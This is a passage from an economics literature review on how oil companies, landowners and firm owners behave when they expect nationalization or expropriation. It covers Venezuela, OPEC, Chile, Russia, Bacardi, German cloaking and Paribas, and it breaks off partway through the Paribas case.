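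Çakır Melek built a model to test whether a long wait for a takeover could have produced the Venezuelan record. In the model, companies hire foreign and Venezuelan workers to pump oil and to explore for more. Exploration adds to reserves, and each barrel costs more to pump as reserves shrink. Venezuelan workers produce less when they have fewer foreign colleagues. In 1961 the companies learn that a takeover will begin in 1968. It brings a growing shortage of foreign workers and rising income taxes, which reach 70 percent by 1975. From 1974 it also brings a subsidy for hiring Venezuelans, which represents political favoritism. The companies respond by exploring less, because the state would take most of the profit from any oil they found.

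The model accounts for about 90 percent of the path of output per worker from 1961 to 1970, and 80 percent of the path to 1980. In the model, the industry's profits end up 65 percent lower after the takeover. A state that had been getting half of every $100 in profit would now get all of $35. An unexpected takeover would have cut profits by only 57 percent in the long run, leaving the state $43, though the immediate disruption would have been worse. This supports the earlier point that a government does better not to announce a takeover long in advance.

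Çakır Melek fed the actual tax rates and the actual loss of foreign staff into the model, so the close fit does not show that fear of a takeover drove the companies. The loss of staff accounts for most of the modeled change in output. When the only change in the model is a tax rise announced ten years ahead, the companies put more effort into pumping, but output stays almost flat because their reserves are shrinking.

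Portillo (2016), in *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs*, objected that the model does not explain how the companies learned of the takeover, and that its companies adjust more slowly than the real ones did. Portillo, an economist at Venezuela's central bank, looked instead at the rent on oil, which is its price minus the cost of extracting one more barrel. An owner who will lose a field on a known date should pump more until that rent reaches zero in the final year, because any profitable barrel left in the ground goes to the next owner. The rent in each year therefore suggests how much longer the owner expects to keep the field. By this measure, the time the companies expected to have left fell sharply after 1958, seventeen years before the handover.

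The companies may have had a shorter horizon because their concessions were running out, rather than because they feared a seizure. The 1943 law had given them forty-year concessions, so most would have expired in 1983 even without a seizure, and after 1958 the companies could not get new ones. A company whose concession is about to expire has the same reason to stop investing in its fields as one that expects to have them seized.

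Taxes may have mattered too, though probably less through the 1958 increase alone than through the state's total share of profits, which was about 90 percent by the early 1970s. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation* (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013) cites simulations in which income taxes barely change drilling and production, but an international company can drill elsewhere, as Shell began to do in the 1960s. The Persian Gulf had far cheaper oil, and the United States, a major customer for Venezuelan oil, limited imports from 1959. Drilling and employment had also started to fall in 1957, a year before the decree. All these pressures discouraged exploration at about the same time, so one country's record cannot separate their effects.

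### The oil shock of 1973

In the late 1970s, the economists Ali Johany and Walter Mead proposed that oil companies' fear of losing their concessions had shaped the world oil market. Until the early 1970s, Western companies decided how much oil to pump in most Persian Gulf countries. The governments then took control, and in the winter of 1973–74 the price of oil roughly quadrupled. The usual explanation is that OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, acted as a cartel and held back output.

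Johany's thesis, *OPEC is not a cartel* (1978), attributed the price rise to the change of owner. The companies doubted that they would keep their concessions, so they cared little about future sales and pumped fast. The governments did not fear losing the oil and could wait. The price would therefore have risen once the governments took control, even if each had set its output independently. In the earlier arithmetic, a 10 percent hazard rate tripled the pace of extraction, so transferring the oil from threatened owners to secure ones would cut output by two thirds.

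A later article, *OPEC and the price of oil*, argued that the price rise then sustained itself because it made the governments even more patient. It also suggested that consuming countries could lower the price by making OPEC members' investments abroad safer. The reasoning is the same as in the argument about Swiss bank accounts. A government that thinks a Western state might freeze its deposits would rather leave its oil in the ground.

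Adelman (1986), in *Oil producing countries' discount rates*, argued that, contrary to this account, the governments were impatient. Small oil states had committed to spending most of their income or even more, so they behaved like companies deep in debt, and they had little but oil to rely on. Adelman did not conclude that they would pump faster than the companies had, because impatience also discourages spending on wells, so its net effect on output depends on costs.

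Output did not fall as the simplest version of Johany's theory implies. OPEC's production grew by more than 14 percent over the 1970s, much more slowly than in the previous decade but far from a cut of two thirds. Saudi output grew fastest while the government was taking over Aramco. A defender of the theory could reply that both would have grown more if the companies had kept control, but nobody can observe that.

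Statistical tests have not settled the matter. In 1985 James Griffin compared four explanations of OPEC's behavior, including Johany's. According to Youhanna (1994), in *A Note on Modelling Opec Behavior 1983–1989*, the best fit was a cartel whose members partly share out the market. Dahl and Yucel (1989), in *Dynamic Modeling and Testing of OPEC Behavior*, tested the property-rights account with quarterly exports from ten OPEC members. If governments and companies valued the future differently, the response of exports to interest rates should have changed as governments gained control of output. They found such a change only in Algeria, and it did not support the theory.

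This is weaker evidence against Johany than it seems. The data begin in 1971, when takeovers were already under way. Smith (2003), in *Inscrutable OPEC?*, also showed that the standard tests of OPEC's behavior have very low power, so they would often miss a real effect. Griffin's evidence for a cartel was that members' output rose and fell together, but Smith pointed out that competing producers' output would also do this when demand changed. Using a new method, Smith did find strong evidence that OPEC members cooperate. An effect of ownership is still possible, but it is less necessary to explain the price.

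If the new owners were more patient, state companies should pump more slowly than private ones. Using records of individual firms, Ludwig (2012) found that state-owned companies reduce their output by 3.5 percent a year, other things being equal, while private ones hold theirs constant. Ludwig's explanation is that private companies produce at full capacity because they might be expropriated. But the state companies did not cut output in this way before 1997. Ludwig's model allows for a delay, since state companies with limited capacity have little output to hold back at first, but restraint that began in 1997 cannot have raised the price in 1973.

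### Why companies may start slowly and finish fast

Bohn and Deacon compared countries instead of looking for a change at a single date. No one records how likely a seizure is, so they built an index of ownership risk from each country's type of government and its political violence and instability. They weighted each factor by how strongly it was associated with low investment across the economy, then compared the index with the use of forests and oil. Countries with riskier ownership had less forest cover but slower oil production, which fits their argument that the effect of risk depends on how much capital extraction needs. But civil unrest can also slow an oil industry by damaging pipelines and driving away engineers, even if its owners don't fear expropriation.

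Companies may also delay investment and production to make a seizure less attractive. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *I'll pay you later*, examined 2,620 oil and gas fields in 49 countries, owned or operated by seven large Western companies. The fields started production between 1974 and 1999. In countries with few legal or political limits on their rulers, investment, production and tax payments all came about two years later in a field's life than elsewhere. The delay remained after they allowed for location, climate, reservoir size and type of fuel. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, which summarizes the research, estimates that the delay costs the average country with weak institutions about $120 million a year.

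In the model, a government compares what it could seize now with what it would collect later if it kept its word. If it breaks the agreement, the company never invests there again. Suppose a field will earn the company $100 million after tax this year, and the courts have a 40 percent chance of blocking a seizure. Seizing the profit is then worth $60 million to the government on average, so it keeps its word only if the future revenue it would lose is worth at least $60 million today. A company can meet this condition by starting small and letting investment, output and taxes grow, so that in the early years the government has little to seize and expects much more tax revenue later. Once the promised taxes start to arrive, the company no longer needs to hold back, and in the data the delay disappears about twenty years after a company enters a country.

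Countries with weak institutions also tend to have bad roads and slow permits, which could delay a field without any fear of seizure. Paltseva and colleagues therefore extended their data back to 1960, when Western governments still used force to protect their oil companies. In 1953, for example, American and British intelligence had backed a coup against Iran's prime minister, who had nationalized the country's British-owned oil industry. Between 1968 and 1973 that protection faded. Fields in the two groups of countries had developed at the same pace in the early 1960s, but just after the change, those in countries with weak institutions ran six years behind. (Paltseva and colleagues had put the delay at five years in a draft three months earlier.)

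Roads did not suddenly get worse in 1968, so this is good evidence that the fear of seizure matters, though that fear may not account for the whole delay. Arab producers cut output in 1973–74 in response to American support for Israel, and Saudi Arabia, Libya and Kuwait made deep cuts between 1979 and 1985. These cuts would also have slowed production in countries with weak institutions.

Owners who pump slowly at first can still rush to extract oil later. Holding back makes sense only while it might persuade the government to leave the field alone. Once the owners conclude that a takeover will come whatever they do, waiting no longer protects the field, and they stand to lose any oil they haven't pumped. Paltseva and colleagues might have missed such a rush because they measured the timing of output over the whole life of a field. Most fields probably escaped seizure, and a rush at the others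 would have lasted only a few years.

The slow start also makes a rush to extract oil harder to recognize. If a company planned for output to grow, production will climb for years before a seizure even if the owners don't speed up extraction.

### Seizures come when oil is expensive

High oil prices could lead governments to seize fields and owners to pump more. So if the records of all known seizures showed unusually high output just beforehand, that alone would not establish that owners rushed to pump because they expected a seizure.

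Stroebel and van Benthem studied 2,468 agreements between governments and oil companies in 38 countries. The agreements partly insure governments against low oil prices, because companies pay some tax even on projects that have become unprofitable. In return, companies keep a share of the gains when prices are high, which is also when governments have the most to gain by breaking the agreements. Stroebel and van Benthem found that expropriation was more likely when oil prices were high, when a country knew how to produce oil itself, and when it had less to lose from breaking an agreement. Mahdavi (2014) likewise found that states tend to set up national oil companies when prices are high.

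Suppose that the oil price is high in half of all years, and that companies pump 110 barrels in those years and 100 in the others. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a seizure is 6 percent when the price is high and 2 percent when it is low. Three quarters of seizures then happen in high-price years, so average output is 107.5 barrels in years with a seizure, against 105 over all years. A researcher would find higher output around seizures even though no owner had reacted to the threat.

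Comparing a threatened country with others in the same year removes much of this problem, because they all sell at roughly the same world price. High prices also cannot explain why Venezuelan output grew in the 1960s, when oil was cheap. But the countries can still differ in other ways. *Comment to “Oil Production in Latin America”* describes how the risk of expropriation in the region rose after periods of successful investment. New fields would then have been raising output just as governments became more tempted to seize them.

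Some economists doubt that prices drive seizures. Portillo describes two studies of the same takeovers between 1960 and 2006. One found that high oil prices made nationalization more likely, and the other found little sign of this. The studies may disagree partly because of how they date takeovers. Venezuela's counts as a seizure during a boom if researchers date it to 1975, but as a decision made when oil was cheap if they date it to 1958. The date matters just as much for measuring extraction, because a researcher whose data started in 1974 would miss most of what the companies did.

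Çakır Melek suggests that heavy pumping may also have helped persuade Venezuela's government to nationalize, because it looked as if foreigners were looting the country's oil.

### Cutting pines before the woodpeckers arrive

A cleaner test compares owners who sell in the same market under the same government but face different chances of a taking. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied such owners in the pine forests of North Carolina in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003).

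The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines. American law forbids landowners from damaging its habitat, so an owner whose trees attract the birds may lose the right to cut them, usually without compensation. The owner keeps the land, but much of its value may be in the timber. An owner can avoid this loss by cutting the pines before they are old enough for the birds.

The danger is greatest for owners with land near an existing woodpecker colony. Lueck and Michael used records of more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990 to compare land at different distances from the birds. Owners closer to woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and they cut them younger.

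A high timber price would have encouraged logging both near the birds and far from them, so it does not explain the difference. Unlike oil firms, the owners did not have to weigh faster cutting against the risk of losing expensive wells and pipelines. Woodpeckers do not settle at random, so land near a colony might differ from other land in some way that encourages early logging. But the pattern is what one would expect if owners acted to keep the value of their timber, and it is more direct evidence of this than anything in the oil records.

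These landowners had a stronger reason to act than most owners who expect nationalization, because they could remove the threat by cutting the old pines that would attract the birds. Small stocks are similarly safe in Rodriguez Acosta's model. An oil company that pumps faster keeps the revenue from the oil it sells, but a government determined to own the industry will still take the rest.

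## Company accounts on dividends, cash and exit under threat

An oil company that pumps faster before a takeover still has to move the proceeds out of the state's reach, and production records don't show whether it does. Company accounts might, because they list dividends, cash, debts and profits. But very few of the firms economists have studied this way knew that a government was about to take them over. Most faced a milder or vaguer threat, so the results apply to nationalization only to the extent that the threats are similar.

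### Dividends before a tax deadline

A tax rise with a known date resembles a takeover announced in advance, because owners lose part of any money they take out too late. In 2003 the United States temporarily cut its top tax rate on dividends to 15 percent. Krupa and Utke recount in *Whose Taxes Matter* that owners expected the cut to lapse at the start of 2011, and that it lapsed at the start of 2013. In late 2012 the top rate was due to rise to 39.6 percent, plus a new 3.8 percent surtax on high earners. Those owners would keep 85 cents of a dollar paid in December, but only about 57 cents of one paid in January. For an owner who wanted the money soon, this was like a takeover that leaves owners two thirds of what they have (c = 0.67).

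Hanlon and Hoopes (2014), in *What do firms do when dividend tax rates change?*, found that special dividends surged in the last months of 2010 and 2012. Some firms also paid their regular January dividend in December instead. Both responses were more likely at firms where insiders owned a relatively large stake, which makes sense because those insiders would have paid any increase in dividend tax themselves.

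The data firm Markit counted 233 special dividends in the fourth quarter of 2012, according to The Daily Beast's *fiscal cliff spurs record special dividend payouts*. The normal number for a fourth quarter was 31, according to City A.M.'s *US firms set to hike dividends before tax rise*. Treasury & Risk's *special dividends surge fourfold* (2012) reported that 59 companies in the Russell 3000 share index declared one-time payments between late September and mid-November, up from about 15 a year earlier. More than a dozen of them said they were acting because of the tax.

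Fortune's *Don't believe the hype about special dividends* (2012) argued that the 2012 rush was less unusual than it seemed. The $13 billion in special dividends announced that year was only the fourth-largest total since 1992, and the casino company Wynn Resorts, a prominent example of the rush, had paid a special dividend in six of the previous seven years. But Fortune published its total in early December, before the year was over, and one of the three years with a larger total was 2010, when owners faced the same deadline. Some firms would certainly have paid in 2012 anyway, but those that pay every year are already counted in the normal 31, so they can't explain a rise to 233.

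Congress postponed the increase in 2010, and from 2013 it set the top rate at 20 percent instead of 39.6. Owners had therefore acted twice on the threat of a tax rise that either did not come when expected or was smaller than feared. Even a modest chance of a rise was worth acting on, because a firm with spare cash loses almost nothing by paying it out a few weeks early.

Owners who expect nationalization have more to lose than these shareholders did, but they also run risks that the shareholders did not. A large payout might provoke a government into seizing the firm sooner, whereas a special dividend could not provoke Congress into raising the tax. The shareholders also had no reason to take out money that the business needed, because they would still own their firms in January. The tax deadline is therefore good evidence that owners respond to a date when they lose little by doing so,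 but poor evidence of how far they would go if they were about to lose everything.

### Holding cash where officials can demand it

Cash is the easiest thing for a corrupt official to demand, so a firm threatened by such officials might try to hold less of it. In 2013 Lorenzo Caprio, Mara Faccio and John McConnell reported that firms in more corrupt countries hold less cash. An owner who feared nationalization would likewise want to pay cash out or turn it into something harder to take.

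Comparisons between places can mislead because firms choose where to base themselves, and corrupt places may attract firms that need little cash. Research described by Oxford Law Blogs (2023) avoided this problem by studying a sudden change in the law. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of bribery, which made it safer for American officials to ask for favors. Heavily regulated firms in the more corrupt parts of the country, which the change affected most, increased their cash as a share of assets, presumably to pay for political protection. They also benefited from weaker enforcement, but their share prices fell around the time of the ruling, so investors apparently expected the bribes to cost more than the leniency was worth.

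The two findings may both be right, because cash can attract an official's attention and can buy the official off. Which effect matters more to an owner facing nationalization probably depends on how settled the decision is. While a minister is still undecided, the firm's cash may help change the outcome through lobbying, a negotiated tax or bribes. Once parliament has passed the law, holding cash only leaves more for the state to take. The oil companies that started slowly to protect their fields may have reasoned in a similar way. But American firms worried about bribes are in a very different position from owners who expect to lose the whole business, so the direction of the effect is more useful here than its size.

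### Dividends in political crises

*Political Uncertainty and Dividend Policy* (Huang et al., 2015) found that in years with more international political crises, firms that had been paying dividends were more likely to stop, and firms that had not were less likely to start. This is the opposite of what we would expect if political danger made owners take money out. The effect was stronger for multinational companies and weaker in countries with stable politics and good legal protection for investors. The study used over 112,000 firm-year observations from 35 countries between 1990 and 2008.

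Huang and colleagues think managers were being careful, because a crisis makes outside money more expensive and so gives a firm reason to keep its cash. This can outweigh the fear of seizure. Suppose a crisis brings a 5 percent chance that the state will seize the firm without payment, but also makes borrowing so expensive that a dollar in the firm is worth 10 percent more than a dollar outside it. The dollar in the firm is then worth 1.10 × 0.95, or about $1.05, and the owner should leave it there. If the chance of seizure is 20 percent, the dollar is worth only 88 cents, and the owner should take it out. If most firms in a sample face a small chance of seizure, dividends would fall overall even if the few firms in real danger were paying out all they could.

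Some firms in the same data may have responded differently. Those with low market values or little liquidity were more likely to start paying dividends during crises. Their managers may have wanted to reassure shareholders, or their owners may have wanted to take money out of firms they no longer trusted.

Studies that measure political risk in other ways have found different results. Aziz, El-Khatib and Kowalewski (2023) measured it for individual American companies by searching transcripts of their quarterly investor calls for political language. Companies with more political risk paid higher dividends, and the effect was stronger in well-governed companies with good prospects and few analysts following them. Aziz and colleagues read the dividends as a signal of confidence to investors, which fits this pattern better than owners emptying their firms would. Adra, Gao and Huang (2023), in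 *Geopolitical risk and corporate payout policy*, used an index of geopolitical risk built from news reports. When the index rose, firms bought back fewer of their own shares, partly because their future cash flow was less certain and partly because they feared financial distress, but they did not significantly change their dividends.

None of the three measures separates the risk of losing the firm from other political risks, such as a war abroad or a tariff dispute, which give owners quite different reasons to hold or release cash. Regular dividends are also a poor measure of owners' fears, because managers may avoid changing them out of concern for how investors will interpret the change. Firms can start and stop special dividends and buybacks with less reaction from investors, so these are a better place to look for value leaving before a nationalization.

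### Firms nationalized in Chile

Chile in the early 1970s is a much closer match. Salvador Allende won the presidential election of September 1970 on a program that named the sectors the state would take over, including large mines, banks and important industrial monopolies. He took office in November. State-owned companies produced about 14 percent of Chile's GDP in 1965 and 39 percent by 1973.

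*When the State Takes Over* (González and Prem 2026) uses the annual reports of 71 large Chilean firms from 1967 to 1973. Allende's government nationalized 32 of them, some in early 1971 and others in 1972. The paper compares these 32 with firms in the same sector that stayed private. Under Allende, the nationalized firms' return on assets (yearly profit before interest and tax, divided by total assets) fell by about 11 percentage points relative to the private firms, a drop of roughly 60 percent from its earlier level. The decline was concentrated in manufacturing, where the political conflict was fiercest.

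González and Prem counted the Allende period from his arrival for every firm, including those that still had private owners, because they think firms changed their decisions as soon as they learned that the left would govern. If so, owners rather than state managers may have caused some of the fall in profits. But when González and Prem instead counted from each firm's own takeover, they found a fall of about the same size and no sign that profits had begun to slip beforehand. This is some evidence that owners did not strip their firms in ways that hurt profits.

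The nationalized firms had also followed much the same path as the others from 1967 to 1970. This supports comparing the two groups, but it is weak evidence of how owners behave when they expect a takeover. Allende's victory was a surprise, so for most of those years the owners had little reason to expect one.

Profits are a poor guide to whether money is leaving a firm. Suppose the family's copper mine has $100 million in assets, including $20 million of idle cash, and $40 million in debt. It makes an operating profit of $16 million a year, which it normally pays out. The table shows the effect of four ways to take out more value.

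| What the family does | Return on assets | Debt as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 16% | 40% |
| Pays out the $20 million of idle cash | 20% | 50% |
| Borrows $20 million and pays it out | 16% | 60% |
| Sells copper to its own trading company for $6 million less than the market price | 10% | 40% |
| Skips $4 million of repairs and pays out the savings | 20% | 40% |

Only selling to an affiliate at low prices reduces the return on assets. Paying out idle cash raises it, because the same profit comes from fewer assets, and skipping repairs makes the mine look more profitable until the pumps fail. If some owners chose one method and some another, average profitability might not change.

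Debt is more informative because both large payouts in the table raise it as a share of assets. In Chile, the nationalized firms' debt ratio fell by about 2 percentage points relative to the other firms' after Allende took office. Given the margin of error, a relative rise of more than about 5 points is unlikely, so these owners probably did not take far more borrowed money out of their firms than other owners did. However, the comparison covers 1971 to 1973, which includes months when the state was already running many of the firms.

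The comparison also cancels out anything both groups did. Owners of the 39 firms that stayed private had read the same program and did not know they would be spared. Congress blocked a general nationalization bill, so outside the copper industry the government bought shares, negotiated with owners, or used a 1932 law that let it take control of firms hit by strikes or stoppages. Almost any large firm could have been next. If every owner had paid out a large special dividend in October 1970, González and Prem's method would have shown no difference between the two groups.

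Under the 1932 law, a halt in production gave the government grounds to step in. Where output fell before a takeover, the fall may therefore have caused the takeover instead of being a response to the threat of it.

González and Prem recorded assets, debts, earnings and sales, but their results do not include dividends. The data also leave out Kennecott and Anaconda, the American companies that lost Chile's biggest copper mines, because foreign corporations did not have to file reports with the Chilean regulator. These companies had headquarters abroad to send money to, so they may have found it easiest to take value out.

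### State takeovers in Russia

Sprenger (2012), in *Does Nationalization Work?*, collected 107 Russian takeovers from 2004 to 2008 in which the state's stake passed 25 or 50 percent, and found usable accounts for 82 of the firms. In the year before the takeover, the targets earned a lower return on assets than tens of thousands of other companies in the same industries. This could be because they were selling cheaply to affiliates, or because state companies tended to buy struggling businesses.

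The result is also not very firm, because the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance when Sprenger looked only at deals that took the state from a small stake or none to a majority. Sprenger also describes a 2011 study by Lucy Chernykh of 153 large private Russian companies. The state targeted 26 of them and took over 19 by the end of 2008. Chernykh found that being in a strategic industry made a takeover much more likely, while profitability made no consistent difference.

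Sprenger's main comparison, between each nationalized firm and a similar private one, can't settle whether owners drained firms before the takeover. It was designed to measure what happened afterward, and it found no significant effect on profits, though debt may have risen for a couple of years. Sprenger matched firms on size, revenue, profits and debt in the year before the takeover. If an owner had already drained a firm by then, the method would pair it with a private firm in equally poor condition, and the comparison wouldn't show the draining.

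Many of these owners may have had no waiting period. The Russian government never announced a nationalization program, and in 94 percent of cases the buyer was a state-owned company. Some sellers negotiated a price, as the oligarch Roman Abramovich did when the state gas company Gazprom bought most of the oil company Sibneft in 2005. An owner who hopes to sell has reason to keep the firm in good shape. At the carmaker AvtoVAZ, by contrast, the state took control before arranging formal ownership, by ordering managers to give their votes to its representatives.

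The most notorious Russian case is missing from Sprenger's data. In 2004 the state forced the oil company Yukos to give up its main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz, which became part of the state company Rosneft. Sprenger left Yuganskneftegaz out because it no longer had accounts of its own. As with the copper companies in Chile, there is least data on the firms whose owners were in the sharpest conflict with the state.

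Shareholders can gain from a nationalization. *The Operational Hedging Properties of Intangible Assets* (Doukas and Padmanabhan, 2002) cites a study of 12 firms that France nationalized in 1981 and 1982. Their shareholders received on average about 20 percent more than their shares had been worth, with results ranging from a 3 percent loss to a 44 percent gain. Records from nationalizations that compensated shareholders well should therefore show little extraction of value, even if owners elsewhere extract a great deal.

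### Which companies leave a hostile country

Doukas and Padmanabhan studied American multinationals that gave up foreign operations under political pressure. They found 114 usable announcements in the *Wall Street Journal* between 1965 and 1988. In 43 of these, a government had expropriated the operation, and in 21 it had made a lesser threat, such as a law requiring local ownership. Another 26 were departures from South Africa over apartheid, and the pressure in the rest was unclear.

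Where they could tell from the reports, Doukas and Padmanabhan separated companies that left the country completely from those that kept a stake, a licence or some other tie. The table gives averages for the two groups. The first three rows describe the parent company, mostly in the year before the announcement.

| | Left completely | Kept some ties |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, as a share of assets | 2.4% | 0.5% |
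| Research and development, as a share of assets | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Operations in the country, as a share of the whole company | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Change in share price over two days, relative to the market | No significant change | Fell 1.1% |

They used spending on advertising and research as a measure of intangible assets, such as brands and know-how. Companies that left completely spent about twice as much on both combined. Investors also seemed less worried about companies rich in intangible assets, whose share prices hardly moved when the news came out. The share prices of the other companies fell by about 1 percent.

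Portable assets could well have this effect. In 1977 the Indian government told Coca-Cola to disclose its formula or stop operating in the country, and Coca-Cola stopped. It lost its Indian sales but could keep using the formula and brand elsewhere. Staying on the government's terms would have risked the secret behind its sales in every other country. The more of a company's value lies in something it can use elsewhere, the less it loses by leaving and the more it may lose by staying. A mining company is in the opposite position, because it can't use its ore if it leaves. When Mexico wanted local control of its mines, Anaconda kept 49 percent of its business there.

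The data support this explanation for brands better than for technology. The two groups differed significantly in advertising but hardly at all in research. The difference in advertising comes from a minority of companies, since the median company in both groups had no recorded advertising. Doukas and Padmanabhan counted missing figures as zero for 24 of the 80 companies, but they got similar results when they left those companies out.

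Companies that advertise heavily had another reason to leave South Africa, because operating there risked a consumer boycott at home, while their factories were in no immediate danger of seizure. Companies that left completely also usually had less at stake in the country, which makes leaving easier whatever assets a company owns. Doukas and Padmanabhan also counted some forced exits as complete withdrawals, including Newmont Mining's loss of its Algerian properties, which Algeria had nationalized.

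These companies may not have needed to take much out before they left. If the parent company at home already owned the formula, the trademark or the engineering drawings, the local government could take over only a plant that was worth less without them. A search for large dividends or sudden asset transfers in the last months would then miss the most important step, the company's decision years earlier about which affiliate would own what.

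### The missing dividend records

A direct test would compare firms that expected nationalization with similar firms that did not, tracking their dividends, buybacks and loans to affiliates each month from the first credible threat. None of the studies above does this. The studies of Chile and Russia cover takeovers but don't report dividends. The tax studies do report payments around a known date, but no takeover was involved. The case that owners take money out before nationalization therefore rests mostly on analogy.

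The gap exists partly because private companies often publish no accounts, and a nationalized firm may stop filing them, as Yuganskneftegaz did. Annual figures are also too coarse when the wait before nationalization lasts only a few months. Single cases can't fill the gap, because people tend to remember the ones in which the owner took a lot. The large dividends at the Argentine oil company YPF, for example, are well known partly because the state later seized the company. A list of such cases would leave out owners who saw a takeover coming and paid out nothing unusual.

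The Chilean archives might still show whether firms raised dividends when they expected nationalization. The company reports that González and Prem used include managers' letters to shareholders about the year's business, and many of these probably mention dividends. Allende's program named only some sectors, so a researcher could check whether firms in those sectors paid out more after the September 1970 election than firms in other sectors. This comparison would not detect money taken out secretly.

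## Case histories of brands, subsidiaries and legal ownership moved before a seizure

An owner can also keep value from the state by changing who holds a trademark, a foreign subsidiary or the firm itself. This would not appear in dividend records, but it sometimes appears in registries, court cases and parliamentary reports. Four cases are documented well enough to follow from the first threat to the outcome. They range from a rum maker that kept its most valuable property out of the government's reach to two British utilities that changed only the names on a share register.

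### Bacardi's name and yeast

Bacardi began making rum in Santiago de Cuba in 1862. In October 1960, about 21 months after Fidel Castro took power, his government confiscated everything the company had in Cuba and paid nothing. According to Bacardi's *The BACARDÍ Story*, the company had already moved its trademarks and yeast strain out of the country, and it kept making rum abroad.

A trademark lets its owner stop others from selling under a name, and each country grants and enforces its own trademarks. Cuba could take the Cuban trademark, and it sold rum from the old plant as Bacardi. But a Cuban decree did not bind judges in New York, where a court had ruled in 1936 that a Bacardi cocktail had to be made with Bacardi rum. If the confiscated Cuban company had still owned the foreign trademarks, its new managers could have gone to foreign courts as the apparent owners. Because ownership had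 already moved outside Cuba, they had a much weaker case. According to the brewing magazine Brauwelt, Cuba lost the trademark battles abroad and switched to the name Havana Club.

Bacardi moved its yeast even more easily. A master blender at the company called the yeast Bacardi's biggest asset in the Los Angeles Times' *Bacardi, and its yeast, await a return to Cuba* (2011). A distiller can grow any amount of yeast from a small sample, so sending some to Puerto Rico and Mexico cost little and did not interrupt production in Santiago. The government could still seize the yeast left in Cuba, so Daniel Bacardi, who knew he could not leave the country for several more weeks, planned for his most loyal staff to kill it.

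The distillery had to stay because its stills and warehouses were expensive to move, officials would have noticed them at the port, and taking them apart would have stopped the income from them. The state therefore got a working distillery, but not its yeast or the right to use its famous name in foreign markets.

It is less clear how much of this the owners did because they expected a seizure. Bacardi had operations in five other countries by 1960, according to Fortune (2014). The first, a bottling business in Spain, opened in 1910. Cocktail Wonk's *Bacardi Rum Distilleries Around the World* dates Bacardi's Mexican distilling to 1931 and its plant at Cataño in Puerto Rico to 1958. Distilleries abroad needed the yeast to make the same rum, so the shipments may have been routine. Only the killing of the yeast in Santiago has no ordinary business explanation. The company's history praises the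 transfers as clever, but it was written after the seizure.

A firm can lose a brand even when it could have moved it abroad. Havana Club had belonged to José Arechabala, S.A., another Cuban distiller that the government confiscated. Balañá-Vicente's *Expropriation of Intellectual Property Rights* traces the name from the family firm to the state exporter Cuba Export and its French partner Pernod, and a competing claim from the same firm to Bacardi. In principle, Arechabala could have moved its brand out of Cuba as easily as Bacardi did. A likely reason Bacardi kept its name and Arechabala lost Havana Club is that Bacardi had businesses in several countries that used its name every day and could pay lawyers to defend it.

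### German companies behind neutral owners

During the First World War, enemy governments seized the foreign subsidiaries and patents of German companies. As a second war approached, the companies tried to prevent a repeat. They feared that their assets would be expropriated as enemy property, not nationalized, but the problem was similar because they could not move a factory in New Jersey out of the country.

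They responded by changing its apparent owner, a practice that historians call cloaking. According to a Times Higher Education review of a book by the historians Aalders and Wiebes, the German company transferred the foreign asset on paper to a firm in a neutral country but kept actual ownership and control. Aalders and Wiebes identified the Wallenberg family's Enskilda Bank in Sweden as central to this practice. The bank acted as a cloak for the chemical company I.G. Farben and the engineering company Bosch.

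Suppose a German company that expects war with America sells its New Jersey factory to a Swedish bank for a token sum, and the bank secretly agrees to sell it back at the same price after the war. If war comes, the public record will show a Swedish owner. But American investigators may find the secret agreement if it is written down, and if it is only spoken, the bank may decide to keep the factory.

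Kobrak and Wustenhagen (2006), in *International investment and Nazi politics*, argued that companies practised cloaking largely without the Nazi government's help and often against its wishes. Some historians had treated it as part of the government's economic preparations for war. Companies also had commercial reasons, such as avoiding tax and moving capital between countries more freely, and some wanted to hide foreign assets from their own government as well as from foreign ones. A transfer to a Swedish bank in 1938 therefore does not show which government the owner feared most, or whether tax was the main reason.

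In the United States, cloaking failed to protect some of the largest companies. In 1942 the American government seized American Bosch, which had a Swedish owner on paper, and General Aniline & Film, a chemical company that I.G. Farben had put under a Swiss holding company. Switzerland took the General Aniline seizure to the International Court of Justice, which declined to hear the case in 1959 because the holding company had not yet exhausted its remedies in the American courts. In 1965, more than twenty years after the seizure, the American government sold General Aniline and shared the proceeds with the Swiss holding company to settle its claim.

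Assets moved to neutral countries were not entirely safe either. *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* describes the Allies' wartime campaign to stop German assets from escaping abroad. In 1945 and 1946, Allied pressure forced Switzerland to freeze and register the German assets it held. An owner who hides property in a third country therefore depends on its government to resist pressure from the government that wants the property.

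The share of hidden German assets that governments seized is hard to estimate, because the most successful schemes would have left no sign of a German owner. The known cases therefore probably make hiding ownership look less effective than it was.

### Paribas and its Swiss bank

Paribas was the largest investment bank in France, with business in more than 40 countries. In the late 1970s its board feared that the left would win the coming elections and nationalize the bank. *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, a history of the company, recounts that the board set up ventures in Spain, Italy, West Germany and England, partly to get capital out of French jurisdiction. The left lost, but the threat returned when the Socialist François Mitterrand won the presidency in May 1981.

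The bank's chairman, Pierre Moussa, was a friend of several new ministers and began by negotiating. He proposed to split off the foreign business into a separate company, of which the state would own only 20 percent. According to White (1981), in *An unacceptable face*, he warned the finance minister, Jacques Delors, that Saudi Arabia and Brazil would be hostile to a nationalized bank and that a large American oil company had the right to cancel its contract if the state took over. Moussa thought he had persuaded the government. But the bill that went to parliament on September 17 covered all of Paribas, with only a promise to sell its foreign holdings later.

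Moussa seems to have prepared another plan before then. Brooks (1981), in *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal*, reconstructed how it worked:

1. Moussa transferred the formal ownership of almost $200 million in international assets from the French parent company to its Swiss subsidiary, Paribas-Suisse.
2. He moved the ownership of Paribas-Suisse itself from the parent to other subsidiaries, which made it harder for the French government to block a sale.
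3. In October a Swiss company called Pargesa offered $420 million for Paribas-Suisse. Its backers included Power Corporation of Canada, in which Paribas had held a minority stake, and the New York investment bank A.G. Becker, of which Paribas owned more than 20 percent.

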